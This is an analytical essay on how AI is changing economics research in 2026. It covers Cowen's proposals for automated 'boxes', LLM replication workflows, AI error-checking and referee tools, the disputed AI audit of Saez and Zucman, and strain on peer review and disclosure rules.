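
Kling, in *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, objects that marginalism is an exercise in logic, while language models look for patterns and "are only logical by accident". That description was outdated by September, when models were producing long mathematical proofs that computers could check. His historical comparison is stronger. In 1947 the economist Tjalling Koopmans attacked the National Bureau of Economic Research for collecting economic indicators without a theory, and his side won for the rest of the century. If Cowen's forecast is right, that result will be reversed. The old objection still applies to the new methods, because a pattern can break when policy changes, and without a theory it is hard to know when it will.

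Bill Benzon, who criticised Cowen's 2013 forecast on similar grounds, responds in *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) to Cowen's claim that language models give people new ways of understanding language. Benzon asks how that can be when nobody understands how the models work. He concludes that Cowen seems to have given up on understanding the world and to be waiting for the machines, though he admits to "a bit of hype of my own" in putting it that way. Cowen's answer, at the end of the chapter, is that economists may never have understood as much as they thought, and that their intuitive results served partly as a "security blanket". That may be true, but Benzon is right that successful prediction is different from human understanding.

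### Update buttons and boxes

If methods change this much, the paper may no longer be the best way to deliver results. In March, Cowen asked in *When will “the research paper” disappear in economics?* what would happen if an economist submitted a data set and some code to a journal. Readers could then ask an AI to use the data and code to write whatever paper they wanted. He would ask it to find what Tyler Cowen would find interesting in the data. He also thought AI could grade past papers and keep improving them.

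In the May post, *Will AI kill the research paper?* (2026), Cowen first imagines a macroeconomics paper with one button that updates the results with the latest data and another that reruns them under five other specifications that the AI finds plausible. Soon the paper would have no single canonical version, and readers would look at versions its authors never wrote. The last step would be a "meta-paper", or "box", that could answer any question about a subject such as fiscal policy, minimum wages or the Industrial Revolution. Readers could add data and run their own robustness checks. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve would spend their careers improving its box on monetary policy and bank supervision instead of writing papers.

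Furman has built a free site, Econvitals, that does part of this. It went live on 23 October and has a wide range of economic data and analysis, including a tool that tracks how far each Federal Reserve official leans towards higher or lower interest rates. Irwin reports that Furman made it in his spare time, mostly with Claude and with a little help from research assistants, and that such work used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. A box that advised the Federal Reserve would have to do more, because officials need to know what effect a change in interest rates would have.

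Cowen also asks whether universities should give tenure to people who build boxes. The idea follows from his expectation that individual papers will stop being scarce within a year or two, which would make prolific researchers far less valuable. A tenure committee would need a way to judge one person's share of a system that many people maintain. Cowen does not know whether the work will be centralised or whether today's top economists will be good at it. He also asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI should receive an economics Nobel Prize, which seems more like a provocation, since that prize has so far gone only to individuals.

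Benzon answered again in *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026), complaining that Cowen pictures the future as more of the current research, with no new questions or theories. That criticism fits the buttons, which only vary an existing study, but it applies less well to Cowen's work as a whole, since the March monograph is largely about new methods.

### Thirty versions of one result

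The buttons also create a statistical problem. Suppose a paper estimates the effect of a policy that actually has none. Its readers update the data five times and each time run six specifications, the original and five alternatives, which makes 30 versions. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Versions of the same paper share most of their data, so the tests would not be independent and the true figure would usually be lower, but still well above 5%.

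A reader who sees all 30 versions can allow for this, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by 30. The danger is seeing only the version that worked. Thousands of people might question a public box, each unaware of what the others had tried. AI could also supply a convincing explanation for whatever they found. According to Penn State, researchers had a language model write four papers about each of 95 patterns in financial data, with each paper offering a different theory to explain the same result.

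To guard against this, a box would need to keep a permanent log of every specification that anyone runs, including the failures, and keep some data out of reach until the search is over. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) combines both safeguards in a study of economic forecasting. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that AI agents make it easy to search through specifications but also give researchers more hidden choices. In his example, independent searches still found methods that beat the original study's benchmarks.

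Reserved data lose their value once users have seen the results and adjusted their questions, so a heavily used box would use them up quickly. The update button could help, because new figures provide a fresh test of any specification users fixed before the figures came out. Furman's system for writing whole papers applies a similar rule. Furman explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that it writes and time-stamps the analysis plan before it produces results.

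A box would also have to save its versions. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, shows that a model can give different answers to the same request even when the settings appear unchanged, partly because companies update their models without notice. He recommends treating each answer as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement. If a central bank acted on a box's answer, it would need the exact data, code and model version, and preferably several runs, to check the answer later. Important decisions would therefore again require something like a canonical version.

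### The nearest working version

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) describe the workflow closest to Cowen's buttons in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. They collected 4,452 replication packages for articles published since 2000 in the top five journals. A language model reruns each article's calculations, compares the results with the published numbers and tests how sensitive the results are. It then looks for faster or more accurate ways to do the calculations, and for extensions that fit the article's goals and assumptions.

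The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). The count does not separate a misprinted digit in an appendix from an error that overturns a conclusion, so it does not show that 78% of the articles are wrong. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used AI on political science papers and fully reproduced 237 of the 251 with accessible packages. The fields differ, and the checks probably differ in strictness too.

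The success rate in this work depends heavily on how success is defined. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalysed the data behind 180 studies. It produced no usable estimate for 11 of them. For the rest, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases but came close to the original effect size in only 24%. Human analysts who had reanalysed some of the same studies did no better.

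The sensitivity test may be more worrying than the discrepancies. Schwartz and colleagues applied it to 1,908 articles, and in 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of these estimates may be minor ones close to zero, where a small change is a large percentage. But readers would want to know when a main result depends on one observation, and few would have had time to check by hand.

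The workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, with no loss of accuracy, and developed extensions for 923 articles, about a fifth of the total. The work is still in progress, especially on the appendices. Schwartz did it as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

On 1 October, Cowen (2026) quoted the abstract in *Merging LLMs and economics research* and added one sentence of his own, saying that "at some point, in some cases" the paper will fade into the background. This is more cautious than his spring posts and fits the evidence better. The workflow starts from a finished article, whose authors have already chosen the question and gathered the data, and its extensions keep the article's assumptions. It does not attempt to combine many studies with conflicting assumptions, as a box on minimum wages would have to do.

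## March to November 2026: AI authors and AI referees put to the test

Judging papers matters more if they become plentiful, and in his March post on when the research paper will disappear, Cowen wrote that AI could already do the judging. Refine, a commercial tool that searches papers for errors, could assess every past paper that someone can upload, and economists could "rewrite the entire history of modern economics" for the cost of the computing. He wondered which 1993 articles in the American Economic Review were really good and which were false. He also asked whether economists still need that journal to certify the best papers, since they can ask AI about a paper's influence as well as its quality.

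A leading journal catches errors, picks out important work and gives authors a status that hiring and tenure committees recognise. Under Cowen's suggestion, AI would do all three jobs. But a tool that is good at one may be poor at the others. For example, it might catch errors reliably but fail to recognise that an error-free paper is trivial.

### Refine and the search for errors

Ben Golub, a professor of economics and computer science at Northwestern University, founded Refine with Yann Calvó López. Princeton (2025), summarising a talk by Golub, describes Refine's output as referee-style feedback. According to the listing *Refine (refine.ink)*, the service runs more than two hours' worth of computing jobs in parallel for each paper and returns comments in 20 to 40 minutes. It looks for mistakes in statistics and methods, gaps in mathematical reasoning, contradictions between text, tables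 and citations, and a general lack of rigour.

The tool works best on papers that consist mainly of reasoning, according to Velikov's notes. In empirical papers it can check whether the authors calculated their standard errors properly, but it sometimes misreads tables and figures in PDFs. This is a problem for Cowen's project, because old empirical papers are usually PDFs with their results in tables.

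Economists have still been impressed. Kling reports in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled* that Cochrane sent Refine a draft booklet on inflation and thought its comments were as good as the best he had received in his career. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* quotes a Financial Times column in which Soumaya Keynes writes that several of the top five journals are already experimenting with Refine. Golub told her that it finds problems in at least a third of papers already refereed at top journals. However, he is selling the tool, and a "problem" could be anything from a small mistake to a fatal flaw.

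Independent tests usually measure recall, the share of known errors that a tool catches. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI catches mistakes in policy evaluation. They run APE, the University of Zurich project in which AI agents write complete economics papers. In early 2025 the best models caught about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they caught five in six, and in July one model reached 99% on papers with a single error each. Recall falls when a paper has several errors, and the models' confidence scores are still too unreliable to show when a person needs to check.

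Other tests gave lower figures. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark with 100 errors planted in ten papers, every system struggled to notice when something necessary was missing. Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of them. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones, and the 100-error benchmark did not count false alarms, which matter a great deal to an editor. If 10 papers in 100 contain a serious error, and a tool catches all 10 but also wrongly flags a fifth of the other 90, then 18 of the 28 papers it flags will be sound.

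*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda 2026) used real errors instead. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, gave three models published theory papers, including one of his own, with mistakes he had helped correct or point out. He asked each model to check the key result and challenged its answer where necessary. He concluded that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the person who suspects it. Cowen's plan for the 1993 volume needs a tool that can both spot a possible flaw and check it, because nobody would be there to point out the weak step.

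### An audit of Saez and Zucman

In October an anonymous author tried something close to Cowen's plan. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately audited 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez, Gabriel Zucman and their co-authors. Saez and Zucman are economists at Berkeley whose estimates of inequality are central to the case for taxing wealth. The models recomputed headline numbers from the original data where they could, and checked sources and assumptions. A third AI agent tried to refute each claimed problem, discarded those it refuted and graded the rest. The result, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, lists 2,035 problems, including 147 serious enough to change a headline number. It finds at least one serious problem in 69% of the papers.

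Cowen (2026) promoted the audit on 28 October in a post of the same title. He called for "a radical revaluation" of the work and of the policy arguments that rest on it. He also wrote that AI will bring large gains and losses in status, that the losses will often outweigh the gains, and that he saw this as one of those cases.

Zucman called the promotion a hit job and said that the research's code and data are public and that other researchers have examined them for years. Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the auditor shared no data or code. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is hopeful about cheap AI replication in general, but he thinks this omission is reason enough to ignore the audit.

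A reader can check some of the listed problems. For example, a study of Danish pensioners compares savings on 31 December, when bank balances are lowest because a yearly payment arrives in January. Other problems are disagreements among economists. One objection in the audit is that a paper assigns the whole corporate tax to shareholders, while government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. Economists have argued about this for decades, and the audit doesn't settle the question by calling one position an error.

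The audit also reports that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim. This could reflect bias in the research. It could also reflect the grading, because the third agent ranked each problem by how far it undermined the headline claim, and an error that made that claim too weak would hardly undermine it. Without the same audit of other economists' work, it is hard to know what is normal. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow flagged discrepancies in most of the articles it checked, though by a different standard. Cowen's call for a radical revaluation therefore came too early, but each finding deserves checking by people who know the data.

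A similar project in astrophysics shows why. It used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 "major errors" in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the project screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism but checked only 659 in depth. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at some of the errors in papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and he found the AI's proposed correction barely readable. Durrett concluded that many of the 872 were the AI's own mistakes and that people were now spending time fixing them.

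### AI authors and AI judges

In April, Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* shared the abstract of a study by the economist Serafin Grundl, who compared AI agents with human economists on the same causal inference tasks. The median estimates were similar, but more of the human estimates lay far from the middle. Cowen remarked that one could read this as the AIs having fewer hallucinations. That is possible, but runs of the same model also tend to make similar choices, and estimates can agree closely and still be wrong.

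Grundl then had three models review the code and write-ups. The reviewers compared 300 groups of four submissions, each with one from a human and one each from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, all three reviewers ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.3-Codex second, Opus third and the human submissions last. "Who comes in last? Hi people!" Cowen wrote.

All three AI judges could be biased toward AI work, because they may like a style of code and prose that language models share. They didn't simply prefer their own work, since Opus ranked itself third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no submission in the contest, gave the same order. Blind ranking by human experts would help to settle whether the judges were biased, as would having a model rewrite the human submissions in its own style before the contest.

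The APE project's own tournament shows that AI judges don't prefer AI work in every setting. As *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes it, a small Gemini model compares papers in pairs on identification strategy (how the study separates cause from coincidence), novelty, policy relevance, execution and scope. A rating system estimates each paper's quality, with a margin of uncertainty, and updates the estimate after every match. The AI papers compete with recent articles from the American Economic Review and a sister journal, and early in 2026 they won only about 5 to 8% of their matches against work of that quality.

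The two results fit together if the human advantage lies in choosing the question. Grundl gave everyone the same tasks, which removed that advantage, whereas APE's agents had to find their own topics. *The Ideation Bottleneck* compared 912 APE papers with 41 published ones to find the source of the gap in quality. In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, posted on 20 November, Cowen (2026) quotes The Economist's report that the difference lies mostly in ideas and much less in execution. The extract also describes a study by Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute, in which an AI referee graded 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The AI papers did better in fields with a lot of existing research to digest, while the human papers did equally well whatever the size of the literature.

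AI can therefore recognise some of the qualities that editors look for, but it is less certain that it can pick out important work. A model judging an article from 1993 can draw on three decades of citations and replies, but it has to forecast how important a new submission will be. None of these studies compared an AI's ranking with a paper's later influence.

### Errors in AI and human papers

The same extract reports two checks for errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier over 1,000 APE papers. All contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error. Some of these severe errors invalidated the paper's headline result. For comparison with human work, The Economist worked with Refine, which drew 100 papers at random from those that the top five journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several frontier models reviewed them, and a person checked them for serious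 errors. The check found 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

The Economist warns that the two checks are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI authors make grave errors eight times as often as people. The checks used different tools and defined a serious error differently. The human papers had also been refereed and revised, while no journal had screened the APE papers. Agents wrote the APE papers between January and April, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. A fairer test would use the same tool to check APE papers and human drafts that no referee has read.

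The human figure is more useful for judging the journals. If one accepted paper in ten has a grave error, referees at the best journals miss a good deal, and Golub's claim about a third of papers looks plausible once it includes lesser problems. In another study in the extract, Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Human and AI mistakes caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, but the human share was larger with better models. Cowen's only comment on the article was "interesting throughout".

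### Shared blind spots

The most detailed comparison of AI and human referees comes from the natural sciences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human referee of each paper. About a quarter of the issues that the AI reviewers raised appeared in no human report. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. They could also list at most five points, while human reports averaged almost nine, and this limit probably helped the AI reviewers' average score.

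Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, even though the models came from three different companies. The AI reviewers shared 16 weaknesses that the humans did not have. Three of these caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the models had too little knowledge of the conventions of small subfields, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, and exaggerated minor issues. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement human referees but should not replace them. The similarity between AI reviewers also weakens the Saez–Zucman audit, whose two auditors were "independent" only in that neither saw the other's work.

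If each referee has a 30% chance of missing a certain error and three referees work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the chance stays at 30%, however many referees an editor consults. A single tool that graded every paper would make the same kind of mistake throughout the literature, with no other referee to disagree. Authors would unintentionally make this worse by using the tool before they submit, as Golub advises them to do with Refine. When a journal then runs it again, most of the remaining errors will be ones the tool can't detect.

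Early checking is still worthwhile. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run drafts through AI before posting them. A search for counterexamples found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The second figure represents only two papers, and if the search also used AI, it would tend to miss the same errors that the authors' AI checks missed.

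*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, works out how a journal could use AI without losing independent opinions. Gans starts from the premise that a human report is valuable for what it adds to the AI's. If both referees read the same AI assessment, they may repeat its mistakes and look into the same matters. If only one reads it, the journal can benefit from the AI's help while the other referee investigates separately. When referees already use similar AI tools privately, an official assessment may help by reducing that use, though giving it to one referee may still be better than giving it to both. Gans suggests that journals assign the assessment at random and compare how much referees disagree under each policy, which they can do without knowing how good the papers are.

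### A fivefold rise in submissions

Journals may have little time for such experiments if AI floods them with papers. Early in 2026 Scott Cunningham, an economist at Baylor University, estimated the effect in what he called "Claude Code fan fiction", which Velikov summarises in *Claude Code 27*. About 12,000 active researchers send some 39,000 submissions a year to 87 economics journals, which have room for about 3,800, or roughly one in ten. If submissions rise fivefold to 195,000 and the space stays the same, journals will accept fewer than one in fifty. Editors now reject about half of submissions without review, which leaves 19,500 for referees. To keep that number steady after a fivefold rise, they would have to reject 90% without review. Cunningham thinks they are heading that way and expects them to rely more on an author's university and reputation.

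Each economist still has a reason to submit more. Cunningham estimates that going from 3 submissions a year to 10 costs about $3,200 in fees and a Claude subscription. If all economists did this, total submissions would rise a little more than threefold, not fivefold, but the acceptance rate would still drop to about 3%.

In his reply, Gans doubts that the flood will come. He spent a year trying to write papers faster with AI and concluded that good ones still take as long as before. He thinks experienced editors can easily recognise a paper with little human thought in it. He also expects journals to raise their standards, as they did when computers made statistical work easier. Finally, he argues that mass-produced papers will lose their value because people can ask an AI whenever they need an answer.

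The data so far fit Gans's view better than Cunningham's. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *How do we know if writing is AI?* (2026) used a commercial detector and found AI-written passages in about a quarter of NBER working papers and almost half of the economics papers on a large preprint server. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) found a less dramatic change in figures from journal editors and conferences, although working papers had begun to grow substantially. At the management journal Organization Science, submissions have risen sharply since ChatGPT's release. According to the World Bank's *Weekly links July 31*, the journal's editors found that about a quarter of submissions were mostly written by AI. These tended to be worse and editors rejected more of them without review, as Gans would predict, but somebody still had to read them.

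Referees use AI too. In *The actual AI problem in academic economics* (Economist Writing Every Day), Mike Makowsky describes long, tidy, bulleted reports whose suggestions turn out to be empty. A proper report takes half a day to a day and a half of unpaid work, while ChatGPT can produce an imitation in under an hour. He guesses that referees at the top journals still make the decision themselves and rewrite the AI's draft, because editors there can hurt their careers. He expects the worst damage at field journals and lower-ranked general ones, which already struggle to find referees. He proposes that economists write fewer papers so that journals can pay for good reviews. The editors of Organization Science found that AI-assisted reviews were harder to read and contained less about data and context. Referees who quietly paste papers into a chatbot also bring shared blind spots to journals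 that never chose to use AI.

### Disclosure and certification

In his posts on the research paper, Cowen proposes no rule for crediting a model as co-author. The closest he comes is asking about a Nobel Prize for Anthropic and OpenAI. Journals treat AI as a tool whose use authors must disclose. The American Economic Association, which publishes the American Economic Review, asks for a brief description of any AI use in preparing a manuscript, including editing. The Journal of Econometrics also has authors state that they take full responsibility for the content. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that of 50 leading economics journals, 34 had only their publisher's general policy and four had no public requirement. He asks what decision the disclosure is meant to inform.

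A journal's approval is hard to replace with a score, partly because of responsibility and partly because a score stops separating authors once everyone can revise until the tool rates their papers highly. But human approval is unreliable too, which is a good argument for Cowen's side. In 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same tenth or so of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If Cunningham is right about overloaded editors, decisions at economics journals will also get noisier. AI could then take over much of the checking, but a tenure committee would still need someone to judge which correct papers were worth writing.

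A group of editors from political science, communication and sociology wants to keep people in that role. Munger's *Peer Review 2027* sets out their plan. It allows authors to use AI, because a ban would be too easy to evade, but holds referees to stricter rules. Journals would put more money and prestige into evaluation and might charge for submissions. They could also cap submissions per author, though the group doesn't yet endorse this. On 4 December, Munger (2026) wrote in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* that the crisis in peer review had gone from "impending" to "present". In two months, reputable journals had asked him to review three papers that he judged largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who said they would not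 act on it.
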